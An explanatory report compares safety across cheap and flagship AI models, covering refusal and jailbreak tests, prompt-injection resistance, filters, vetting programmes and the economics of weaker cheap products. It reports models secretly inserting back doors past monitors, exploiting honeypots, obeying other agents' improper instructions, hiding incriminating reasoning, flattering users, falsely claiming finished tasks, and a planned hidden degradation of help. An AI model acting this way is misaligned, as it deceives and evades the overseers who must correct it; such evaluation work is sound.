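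EASE's results in the jailbreak column are somewhat inflated, because the researchers found the models' weak spots using training examples from the same collection as the test. On malicious requests from real ChatGPT conversations, EASE beat constant reasoning by less than a point for both Qwen models, but by 13.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The main tests also left out harmless requests that look suspicious, which a model trained this way might refuse too often.

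The choice of teacher also kept costs down, because a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters taught the small models better than larger models did, probably because its reasoning was simpler to imitate. A model with 7 billion parameters made too many mistakes. Even after this training, the three models complied with 8% to 12% of the malicious requests from real conversations, so a provider worried about serious misuse would still have to pay for a filter.

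## Are a developer's cheaper models less safe than its flagship?

Researchers can compress an open model and measure the damage to its safety, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models closed. The main evidence on closed models is the test results that the companies publish with each release, in reports called system cards. The cheapest recent models refuse plainly harmful requests about as often as the flagships do. However, they generally have lighter filters and get less testing, and some are easier to trick.

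### Refusing harmful requests

Anthropic tested Claude models as agents, without the safeguards it adds in its products. In one test, it gave each model 61 coding requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as writing malware, and ran each request ten times. In another, the model controlled a computer in an isolated environment and received 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission.

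| Model | Harmful coding requests refused (%) | Harmful computer tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6 | 58.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2 | 79.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5 | 87.5 |

Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more often than Opus 5.5, which costs 40 times as much. The difference was about two of the 61 coding requests and three or four of the 112 computer tasks, so it's best to treat the two models as equal. Haiku 5.5 improved on Haiku 4.5 by much more, so on these tests a model's generation mattered far more than its size.

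Haiku 5.5's high score doesn't seem to come from refusing too much. It helped with 98.9% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted security requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses, compared with 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also ran long conversations through the API in which a simulated user kept trying to make the model break the rules on election content. Haiku 5.5 behaved properly throughout 99% of them, the best result of any recent Claude model in the test.

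OpenAI released three sizes of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Sol is the flagship, Terra is the middle model, and Luna is the cheapest. Terra costs half as much as the older GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The table gives some of OpenAI's results for the models without outside filters, in percent, where higher is better. "Dual-use" requests are for research that could do good or harm. Connectors link the model to outside services.

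| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | 91.1 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 98.9 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| Prompt injections resisted: connectors | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Prompt injections resisted: search and function calls | 91.0 | 94.6 | 89.7 |
| Messages within policy in self-harm conversations | 85.6 | 94.7 | 90.5 |
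| Users' data not overwritten | 83 | 81 | 73 |

The three models score within two points of each other on biology. OpenAI also tested eight other kinds of disallowed content, and Luna scored higher than Sol on six of them, always by less than two points. Luna did much worse on graphic violence, giving acceptable answers to 58.5% of the test prompts, compared with 70.8% for Sol. OpenAI builds these tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so failures are much rarer in ordinary use.

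In July, Sol, the flagship and most expensive model, did worst in the simulated conversations about self-harm. About 14% of its messages broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 5% of Terra's. The August version of Sol, discussed earlier, did better, at about 10%.

Luna failed to protect a user's data in 27% of tests involving complicated computer work, compared with 17% for Sol. OpenAI also found that its larger models made fewer factual errors. A small model can recognise a request for a weapon about as well as a large one, but keeping track of which files belong to the user takes more skill. Such harm comes from mistakes, so a company can't prevent it just by training the small model to refuse more.

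The cheaper Claude models do better on some honesty tests and worse on others. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and looked for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Opus 5.5 did better than the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 on most of them. But Sonnet gave in less often than Opus when a user or an instruction pressed it to say something it believed was false.

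### Resisting attackers

Some cheap models are easier to trick than the flagship, even when they refuse plain requests equally well. Anthropic tested its models against prompt injection with a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes. An attacker allowed 15 tries succeeded in 7.1% of cases against the small model, Haiku 5.5, and in 1.0% against the flagship, Opus 5.5. Against the previous small model, Haiku 4.5, the attacker succeeded in 83.2% of cases.

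Haiku's remaining weakness is mostly in operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded in 24.4% of cases, compared with 4.0% of cases using other tools and 0.2% of coding cases. That matters because Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as built for browser use, among other things.

Real attackers may also get more than 15 attempts, for example by planting instructions on a busy web page. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the formula given earlier for long reasoning applies, with attempts in place of tokens. Anthropic's overall figures imply a *p* of about 0.5% for Haiku 5.5 and 0.07% for Opus 5.5. With 100 attempts, the attacker's chance would rise to 39% against Haiku and 6% against Opus. These estimates are probably too high, since some tasks may be nearly impossible to attack however often someone tries, but a small difference per attempt can still matter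 when attackers try many times.

In a second test, Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models. The attacker ran 54 scenarios 200 times each, and fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5, in line with Anthropic's most advanced models. On coding tasks, 58% of attempts had worked against Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the new small model resists known attacks, though an attacker trained against it might find new ones.

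The gap is bigger among OpenAI's later models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the flagship and, in an appendix, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI tested all three on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacker models. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model resisted without outside filters.

| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
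|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

When jailbreaks were used, Luna, the cheapest model, failed 26.2% of the time in high-risk biology and Astra failed 2.7% of the time, so Luna was nearly ten times as likely to help. Most of this difference doesn't show up in ordinary refusal scores, which are measured without a jailbreak. On those, Luna handled 98.5% of severe biology requests safely and Astra 99.8%.

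Luna scored higher than the more expensive Sol at resisting cybersecurity jailbreaks, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse. Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 2.2% for Astra.

All three did far better than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks. But GPT-5.6 Sol was at a disadvantage, because the attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Comparing the GPT-6 models with each other is fairer, but doesn't show whether Luna does worse because it is small or because OpenAI spent less on training it to resist attacks. The company says only that Sol and Luna had the same types of data and training as Astra. If Luna does worse because of less training, OpenAI could close the gap by spending more on it.

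### When a weaker model is safer

On some tests the cheaper models do better because they are less capable or less persistent. Anthropic gave its models an ordinary job and a harmful one to do in secret, such as leaving a back door in a computer system, while an automated monitor watched. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts. When the monitor could read the reasoning, Haiku almost never succeeded.

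OpenAI found something similar when it gave models very hard hacking problems alongside a honeypot, a planted weakness they were not supposed to exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. Luna was also less skilful, succeeding in about half of its attempts, compared with nearly nine in ten for Sol. None of the GPT-6 models tried to exploit the honeypot, which suggests that training can remove the behaviour from a flagship too.

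The middle model in a family can also behave worst. In another test, models doing a browsing task could find a message board where what appeared to be other AI agents encouraged them to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. GPT-6 Sol, the middle model, took the improper action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra and Luna never did. Luna found the board in 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the others.

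These results make it hard to rank the models in a family from safe to unsafe. A customer worried about an agent deceiving its overseers might reasonably choose the small model, while one worried about hidden instructions on web pages would be better off with the large one.

### Which filters each model gets

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity, one level below its highest rating, "Critical". This was the first time it had rated the smaller, faster models in a family High. All three run behind the same two-stage monitor. Like the cascades described earlier, it starts with a fast classifier, which checks whether a message concerns either field. If it does, a model trained to reason about safety assesses whether the answer is dangerous enough to block.

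Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which help the first stage spot sensitive topics and can pause a suspicious answer until a second check decides whether to stop it. Luna does not have these and relies on an updated version of the classifiers that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 and older models.

OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a difficult test set. It doesn't give separate figures for each model, so outsiders can't tell whether Luna's version catches noticeably fewer cases or about as many.

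At Anthropic, by contrast, the mid-priced Sonnet 5.5 has the same narrower chemical and biological filters as Haiku 5.5. Of these three models, only Opus 5.5 has the broader filters.

Companies sometimes apply safeguards to both their cheaper and more expensive models. In OpenAI's voice service, paid users get GPT-Live-1 by default and free users get the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. OpenAI says it designed the safety systems around both models to be on par with those for its text models.

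### Capability or cost?

Both companies say they match safeguards to what each model can do. OpenAI's choices for GPT-5.6 fit this. On its internal hacking challenges, Terra scored above GPT-5.5 and Luna scored below it. OpenAI gave Terra the new activation classifiers, although Terra is half the price of GPT-5.5, and left Luna with the older kind of protection. A company that looked only at price might have left the classifiers off both models. But two cheaper models are too few to prove much, particularly since Luna is both the weakest and the cheapest.

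Cost could also explain part of the decision. Running an activation classifier on Luna would cost almost nothing, because classifiers of this kind take very little computing, as the earlier figures for probes showed. The larger expenses are training and tuning the classifier separately for each model and running a second check on every suspicious answer, which costs proportionally more on a cheap model. Pausing an answer also slows down a product that OpenAI sells for its speed. None of this looks prohibitive, though OpenAI hasn't published figures for Luna.

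Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 5.5 is a better test, because Sonnet is cheaper than Opus 5.5 but nearly as capable overall. On Anthropic's combined capability index, Sonnet scored 167.93 and Opus 169.12. The two also scored about the same on three tests of whether a model can help make known weapons. But the broader filters guard against the invention of new weapons, and Anthropic judged Sonnet much less capable of helping with that than Opus. Sonnet struggled with long, open-ended research tasks, which limits how far it could replace an expert.

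Anthropic had a commercial reason to choose the narrower filter as well as a safety argument, because a broader one would have blocked some customers' legitimate biology questions and drawn complaints. Saving computing power is an unlikely motive, since both filters probably read the same text and should cost about the same to run.

Astra's extra protection is harder to explain by capability alone. Whenever Astra uses tools, a monitor checks its reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, for instance by moving sensitive data or deleting things, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor has a "significant compute cost" and describes it only for Astra. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models of the same names, and those safeguards didn't include the monitor.

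Astra is certainly more dangerous than Sol or Luna at hacking. It is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. When OpenAI asked the models to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, Sol at most 5.5% and Luna never.

However, the monitor also looks for actions that take no hacking skill, such as deleting the wrong files. OpenAI simulated 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Sol and found 42 serious problems of the sort a user would strongly object to, or about 830 per million tasks. That was 36% fewer than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a similar comparison, Astra had roughly half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. So OpenAI monitors Astra but not GPT-6 Sol, even though the cheaper model appears to behave slightly worse.

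A reasonable defence of this is that Astra can do more damage when it misbehaves, and that OpenAI found it better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. But monitoring a cheap model this closely could cost more than running it, as the earlier estimate for Luna showed. For everyday damage such as lost data, cost explains the difference in monitoring at least as well as capability does.

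### The price of stricter filters

OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but can also get in the way of harmless users. For this reason, it lets people retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

The retry option makes sense only if the danger of an answer depends on the skill of the model that gives it. A weaker model may be able to explain how a known software flaw works, which is all many users want, but not to build a new attack. The option would make much less sense for harms that take little skill, such as encouraging self-harm, because a weaker model's answer could do just as much damage.

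SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two flagships with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A cheap model with a lighter filter may therefore be the better product for many legitimate users, such as biologists with ordinary questions.

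### What companies test only on the flagship

Models within a family differ most, and most consistently, in testing. Several outside organisations examined GPT-5.6 Sol, including SecureBio, the security company Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute, the research group METR, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI. OpenAI reports their results for Sol but none for Terra or Luna.

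| Test of GPT-5.6 | Models with reported results |
|---|---|
| Refusals, prompt injection, mental health conversations, overwriting data | Sol, Terra, Luna |
| Whether the model can control its written reasoning | Sol, Terra |
| Simulated release, using past ChatGPT conversations | Sol |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | Sol |
| Whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning | Sol |
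| Long searches for new flaws in widely used software | Sol |
| Tests by the five outside organisations | Sol |

Testing only the strongest model for dangerous capabilities is often reasonable. Sol couldn't produce a working attack of critical severity against well-protected software, so OpenAI concluded that the weaker Terra and Luna couldn't either. Similarly, OpenAI skipped the tests for designing new biological threats on GPT-6 Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. In a test on fixing laboratory procedures, for example, GPT-6 Luna scored 38.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%.

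The lighter filters depend on the judgement that a cheaper model is less capable, and that judgement is based on fewer tests than the flagship gets. It also has narrow exceptions, where a smaller model is better at a particular task. Terra scored higher than Sol on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Haiku 5.5, which got only automated biology tests, beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to design new ones.

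Results about behaviour can't carry over from a large model to a small one in the same way. If OpenAI had tested only Sol, readers would have thought Terra did much worse on the self-harm test than it does, and Luna much better on the data-overwriting test. The simulated release is meant to predict how often a model will break the rules in normal use, but OpenAI has published no such forecast for Luna, which it later gave to free users.

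The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours, and OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. Luna lacks one of Sol's safeguard layers, so an attacker might need less time to jailbreak it, but Luna is also less useful to an attacker who succeeds. Nobody has published a comparison of the complete products that would show which effect is larger.

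Coverage of small models has improved in some respects. The 2025 system card for GPT-5 concentrated on two main models and put the results for the others in an appendix. The GPT-5.6 card shows results for all three sizes side by side in most of its basic safety tables. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists the company's safety reports, shows separate updates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October 2026.

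Frequent updates can make safety scores harder to apply, because a model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in ChatGPT in August, but says Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. For a time, two customers using "GPT-5.6 Luna" could therefore have different models, and a safety score for one wouldn't necessarily apply to the other.

A high price doesn't guarantee thorough testing either. GPT-5.4 Pro was a premium model in its family, but the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover it. This omission is arguably more serious than leaving out a small model. If a strong model can't do something dangerous, a weaker one probably can't, but tests of the standard version can't rule out dangerous abilities in a more powerful one.

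## Does the same model come with weaker protection when it is free or cheap?

Sol and Luna are different models, so comparing them can't show whether a lower price alone brings weaker protection. That requires comparing free and paid versions of the same model. The most direct attempt is *Safety as a Paid Feature* (2026), published by Failure-First, a project that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses and also sells services. It reports that the free version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 complied with four times as many harmful requests as the paid version. But with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the paid version complied about twice as often as the free one.

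### Free and paid copies of seven models

Failure-First compared the free and paid versions of seven models, using its collection of 133,722 results from attacks on 207 models. It used only prompts it had tried on both versions of a model, so neither version could look worse just because its prompts were harder. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

| Model | Prompts | Free version complied (%) | Paid version complied (%) | Only free complied | Only paid complied | p-value |
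|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 18 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Devstral | 16 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 8.9 points above paid | – | 9 | 5 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 | 36.1 | 77.8 | 6 | 21 | 0.006 |

The three counts for GPT-OSS are reconstructed from its percentages and p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two versions were equally safe.

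These p-values come from McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores every prompt on which the two versions agreed, because those prompts can't show which version is safer. If the versions are equally safe, each remaining prompt is like a coin toss, as likely to count against the free version as against the paid one. DeepSeek R1 gave harmful answers to 12 of the 18 prompts when free and 3 when paid, and all nine disagreements went against the free version. The chance of nine tosses all landing the same way is:

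*p = 2 × (1/2)⁹ = 0.004*

The factor of 2 is there because nine disagreements in the other direction would have been just as surprising. Devstral's six disagreements give 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, which also matches.

Failure-First's post mentions 12 disagreements for DeepSeek, but its p-value of 0.004 fits nine, while 12 would give 0.0005. In a longer report, Failure-First (2026) counts nine disagreements for strict compliance and 12 for a broader measure, which probably includes partly harmful answers. The arithmetic is correct for both measures.

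### The result that Failure-First withdrew

The first draft of Failure-First reported an even more striking result for Llama. Out of 203 prompts, there were 45 where only the free version complied and 12 where only the paid version did, a ratio of 3.75 to 1. Chance would have been a very unlikely explanation for such an uneven split across 57 disagreements.

But in 29 of the 45 cases, the paid version had returned nothing because of a technical fault, and the analysis had counted these empty replies as refusals. Without those 29 cases, the split is 16 against 12. Failure-First then kept only the prompts with usable answers from both versions, which left 45 of the original 203 prompts and a split of 9 against 5. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 42% of the time.

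Failure-First deserves credit for publishing the correction, which made its own findings less dramatic. The mistake is easy to make in this kind of research, because a broken server gives no harmful answers, so an automated count treats it as safe. Unusable answers are also common. When Failure-First had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 2,699 results, the model classed 31.8% as impossible to grade.

### Testing seven models at once

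Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as good evidence. But if someone tests seven models that have no real differences, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.007. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS pass this stricter test, but Devstral doesn't.

The two best-supported results point in opposite directions, so they are good evidence that two copies of a model can behave differently, but not that the free copy is usually worse. The paid copy of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B also complied more often than the free one.

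The free version did worse for five of the seven models. Seven coin tosses would produce five or more heads 23% of the time, which is the p-value Failure-First reports for the whole group. That figure counts only results that go against free versions. Including equally lopsided results in their favour doubles it to 45%.

The samples are also small. If Llama's 8.9-point gap were real and its two versions kept disagreeing on about three prompts in ten, Failure-First would need about 300 prompts, rather than the 45 it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even DeepSeek's result depends on only 18 prompts, which would amount to fewer than 18 independent tests if some were variations on the same attack.

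### Why two copies of a model can differ

Failure-First accessed every model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that run models. The models in the table are all open, so any company can download them and set its own price. Different companies may therefore have run the free and paid versions of the same model. DeepSeek may not have run either version of R1 in the test, in which case the gap between them is not evidence of how DeepSeek treats its own free users.

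Hosts can differ in many ways that affect refusals. One may format the conversation differently, add its own instructions, allow more randomness in the answers or limit their length. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens before it finishes thinking gives no answer, so it can't give a harmful one. Results from different dates can also differ, because a host may have changed its settings in between.

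Failure-First offers three possible reasons why a free version might be less safe. The host might quantize it more heavily, leave out safety instructions to save tokens, or skip filters that it runs for paying customers. All three would save money, but they are guesses, since the study had no access to the hosts' configurations. Quantization fits the mixed results best, because it can make a model refuse more or less often. Leaving out instructions or filters should only make the free version less safe, so neither explains why GPT-OSS and Nemotron were less safe in their paid versions.

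A more convincing test would compare the free and paid versions from one host, on the same day and with the same settings, and try each prompt several times. Comparing two paid copies from different hosts would also help. If those differed as much as the free and paid copies of DeepSeek R1 did, price would probably have little to do with the difference between the free and paid copies.

Failure-First describes a gap like this as unfair to people who can't afford to pay. But if a free model agrees to help with a cyberattack, the main victim is the person attacked, who may well be a paying customer. Poor protection harms free users themselves when a model flatters them, misleads them or handles a crisis badly, which this test of harmful requests didn't measure.

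### What a ChatGPT subscription changes

ChatGPT's free users mostly get a small model, and subscribers can get one too once they reach a usage limit. With GPT-5, for instance, a smaller "mini" version of each model handled requests after the limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The switch depends on how much someone has used ChatGPT that day, so a heavy user with a subscription may get the small model more often than a light user would expect.

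In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, Sol, which people paid for, was more careful with users' files than Luna but no safer to talk to in a crisis.

A user's plan can also affect how often their answers come from a reasoning model. In the GPT-5 system card's jailbreak tests, the fast model gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of prompts about nonviolent crime and similar wrongdoing, and the thinking model to 0.5%. OpenAI no longer switches free users to a reasoning model automatically, so free users probably get less of this protection than subscribers. However, these figures compare two different models, and they measure resistance to deliberate misuse.

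OpenAI has published one comparison of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) that comes much closer to testing the same model on free and paying users. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave GPT-5's fast model to some ChatGPT users and compared a random sample of its answers with those of the previous model, GPT-4o. Sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

That leaves sycophantic answers at 31% of their old level for free users and 25% for paying users. If both groups started at the same level, free users now get about 24% more of them. But OpenAI didn't give the starting levels, and if paying users started more than about 24% higher, free users now get fewer.

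OpenAI called these results preliminary and gave no margin of error, so even the six-point gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, the most likely reason is that the two groups use ChatGPT differently. A request for code gives a model fewer chances to flatter the user than a question about whether to quit a job. The new model brought a large improvement for both groups, much larger than any difference between them.

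### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

The clearest case of one model with two levels of protection involves two paid products at the same price. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single new model under two names, both priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strict filters. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those filters removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

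Fable's filters detect three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a filter flags a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic's early figures showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions. Like OpenAI's retry option, this works because the weaker model can't complete the most dangerous requests (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). When a filter flags a harmless question, an answer from Opus is much more useful than a refusal.

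Fable and Mythos share one model, so anyone who gets past Fable's filters has more or less the same access as a Mythos user. Anthropic therefore tested the filters heavily. With them on, Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test tried to evade them. Outsiders in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the filters and found no universal jailbreak. The filters are strong, but they probably won't hold permanently, because the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

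The pair also provides a rare measurement of how much filters reduce capability. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version of Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding. Fable 5.1, the same model with its public safeguards on, scored 55.8%. An older Opus model took over whenever the filters were triggered, which probably explains most of the 5.1-point difference. Some of it could be variation between runs. The drop would be much smaller for people who never ask about security or biology.

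Anthropic has been making the filters more precise. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters interrupt the average session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about 60% less often than Fable 5's did. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the public model look for software flaws, though the model still won't develop attacks that exploit them. The biology filters react 85% less often to harmless questions about basic biology and medicine, but Fable still passes life-science research requests to an Opus model.

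Fable customers pay more than Opus customers and face stricter filters. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that Fable should be compared with Opus rather than Mythos, because Anthropic was never going to sell Mythos to everyone. Without Fable, the public would have gotten Opus in all cases instead of 5% of them.

Anthropic also required customers to let it keep all their traffic to Fable and Mythos, its most expensive models, for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It had no such general rule for its cheaper models.

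Anthropic had planned one restriction that users wouldn't see. Fable would have given deliberately less effective help with requests that looked like work on building advanced language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after many customers objected, and such requests now go openly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had preferred a hidden safeguard because attackers can't easily probe one, and it warned that the visible version would catch more harmless requests.

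The objections were reasonable, because a customer who knows hidden limits exist can't tell a restricted answer from a poor one. Hidden limits would also make comparisons like Failure-First's unreliable, since a tester might record a deliberate restriction as a weakness in the model.

### Restrictions that depend on vetting

Customers must pass verification as well as pay to use Mythos. Anthropic runs one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Each removes only the safeguards that get in the way of work in that field, so a vetted biologist still has the hacking filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, teams approved for the cybersecurity programme can also get advanced security capabilities on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

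OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels with GPT-5.5. Everyone got the ordinary model with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with safeguards that interfered less with work such as analysing malware. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version for authorised attacks on a company's own systems. According to The Decoder, an ordinary filter may block a researcher who has to reproduce a known flaw in order to fix it.

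OpenAI says a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. It considers who the applicant is, what they plan to do, how risky that is and how much they could improve cybersecurity more widely. Customers may use the model only for internal work on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass access on to their own customers. Some safeguards stay on even after approval.

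In August 2026, OpenAI extended the programme with two tiers, Blue and Red, and a new model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers because of concern that criminals could use it to step up their attacks, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

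Vetting can also be unfair. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to certain organisations in the United States, so an equally trustworthy hospital in Kenya couldn't buy access at any price. A well-known security company can also prove its good intentions more easily than a talented student can. Approved customers still have to pay for what they use, so someone who passes every check may be unable to afford the model.

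### Grok and restrictions that depend on payment

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, tried rationing by price in January 2026. People on the social network X had been using Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. People could still use them without paying in Grok's separate app and on its website.

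The same day, a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the change simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service and called it insulting to victims of misogyny and sexual violence.

X argued that limiting the tools to subscribers would make it easier to hold abusers to account. This is partly right, because a payment usually leaves a name and a card number. A fee also puts off people who would misuse a free tool on a whim, so the number of abusive images may well have fallen. But the fee doesn't protect a woman from a subscriber who wants to alter her photograph. X didn't ask subscribers what they wanted the tool for, and a monthly fee is a small obstacle to someone determined to humiliate a former partner.

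A trusted access programme can justify lighter filters because it gives the company some evidence that the customer will use the model well. Payment provides very little such evidence. Payment also can't make an illegal image legitimate, whereas a system owner's consent can make a security test legitimate. On January 14, X announced that it was blocking users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok on the network to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

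## Do companies have reason to give cheaper products less protection?

Some cheap AI products have lighter safeguards than expensive ones, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the company was trying to save money. Economic theory can show when a company would gain by giving a cheap product lighter safeguards, and which safeguards it would be tempted to cut. Both depend a good deal on whether a safeguard benefits the paying customer or someone else.

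### Thin margins

Suppose a safeguard costs 5 cents per million tokens. The table shows how it would affect the profit from two models, using invented prices and costs.

| Per million tokens | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of running the model | $0.80 | $12.00 |
| Margin | $0.20 | $8.00 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Share of the margin lost | 25% | 0.6% |

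The cheap model also has to produce far more text to earn the same money. To make $8 million before paying for the safeguard, the company must sell a trillion tokens from the expensive model or 40 trillion from the cheap one. The safeguard would then cost $50,000 on the expensive model and $2 million on the cheap one.

Some safeguards, such as activation probes, get cheaper along with the model they guard. Thin margins can still make them a heavier burden on a cheap product:

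*share of margin lost = overhead × cost of the model ÷ (price − cost of the model)*

With an overhead of 5%, the cheap model in the table would lose 20% of its margin and the expensive one 7.5%. A free product has no margin, so any safeguard adds to the company's loss.

However, losing a quarter of the margin isn't in itself a good reason to drop a safeguard. The company should compare the 5 cents per million tokens with the losses that the safeguard prevents. If a serious incident would cost the company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the safeguard pays for itself by preventing one incident in every 200 trillion tokens, whatever the model's price. A company would have less reason to protect the cheap model if that model were less likely to cause an incident, which is the capability argument Anthropic and OpenAI make.

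The margin matters more when a safeguard would turn a profit into a loss, or when the company can't raise its price without losing customers. A company may also give all its models too little protection because other people bear most of the harm. If an incident does $100 million of damage and the company pays for only $10 million of it, spending $20 million to prevent the incident would benefit society but leave the company worse off.

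### Making the cheap version worse on purpose

A company might also weaken a cheap product to protect sales of an expensive one. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyses a monopolist that knows what kinds of customers it has but can't tell which kind each customer is. If the cheap version is good, customers who would pay a high price will buy it instead of the expensive one. Making the cheap version worse discourages them from switching, so the seller can charge more for the best version.

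In an invented example that follows their model, casual customers will pay $10 for each unit of quality, and keen customers will pay $15. There are two casual customers for every keen one. A product of quality *q* costs *q*²/2 dollars to make, so at a quality of 10 it costs $50. The best version has a quality of 15, and the seller sets its price just low enough that keen customers still choose it.

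| | Cheap version has quality 10 | Cheap version has quality 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the cheap version | $100.00 | $75.00 |
| Price of the best version | $175.00 | $187.50 |
| Profit from two casual customers | $100.00 | $93.75 |
| Profit from one keen customer | $62.50 | $75.00 |
| Total profit | $162.50 | $168.75 |

The seller loses $6.25 on the casual customers and gains $12.50 from the keen one, who now pays more for the same product. As the number of keen customers grows, the seller has reason to make the cheap version even worse. If there were two keen customers for every casual one, the seller would do best to stop selling the cheap version.

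In this model the worse version is also cheaper to make. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, showed that a company may make a product worse even when this saves nothing. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes their example of a laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990. It was much cheaper than IBM's existing model and 50% slower, but the only difference between the two was a few extra chips that IBM had added to slow the cheap one down.

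McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when this pays if both versions cost the same to supply. For each customer, we can calculate:

*share of value kept = (value of the damaged version − cost) ÷ (value of the full version − cost)*

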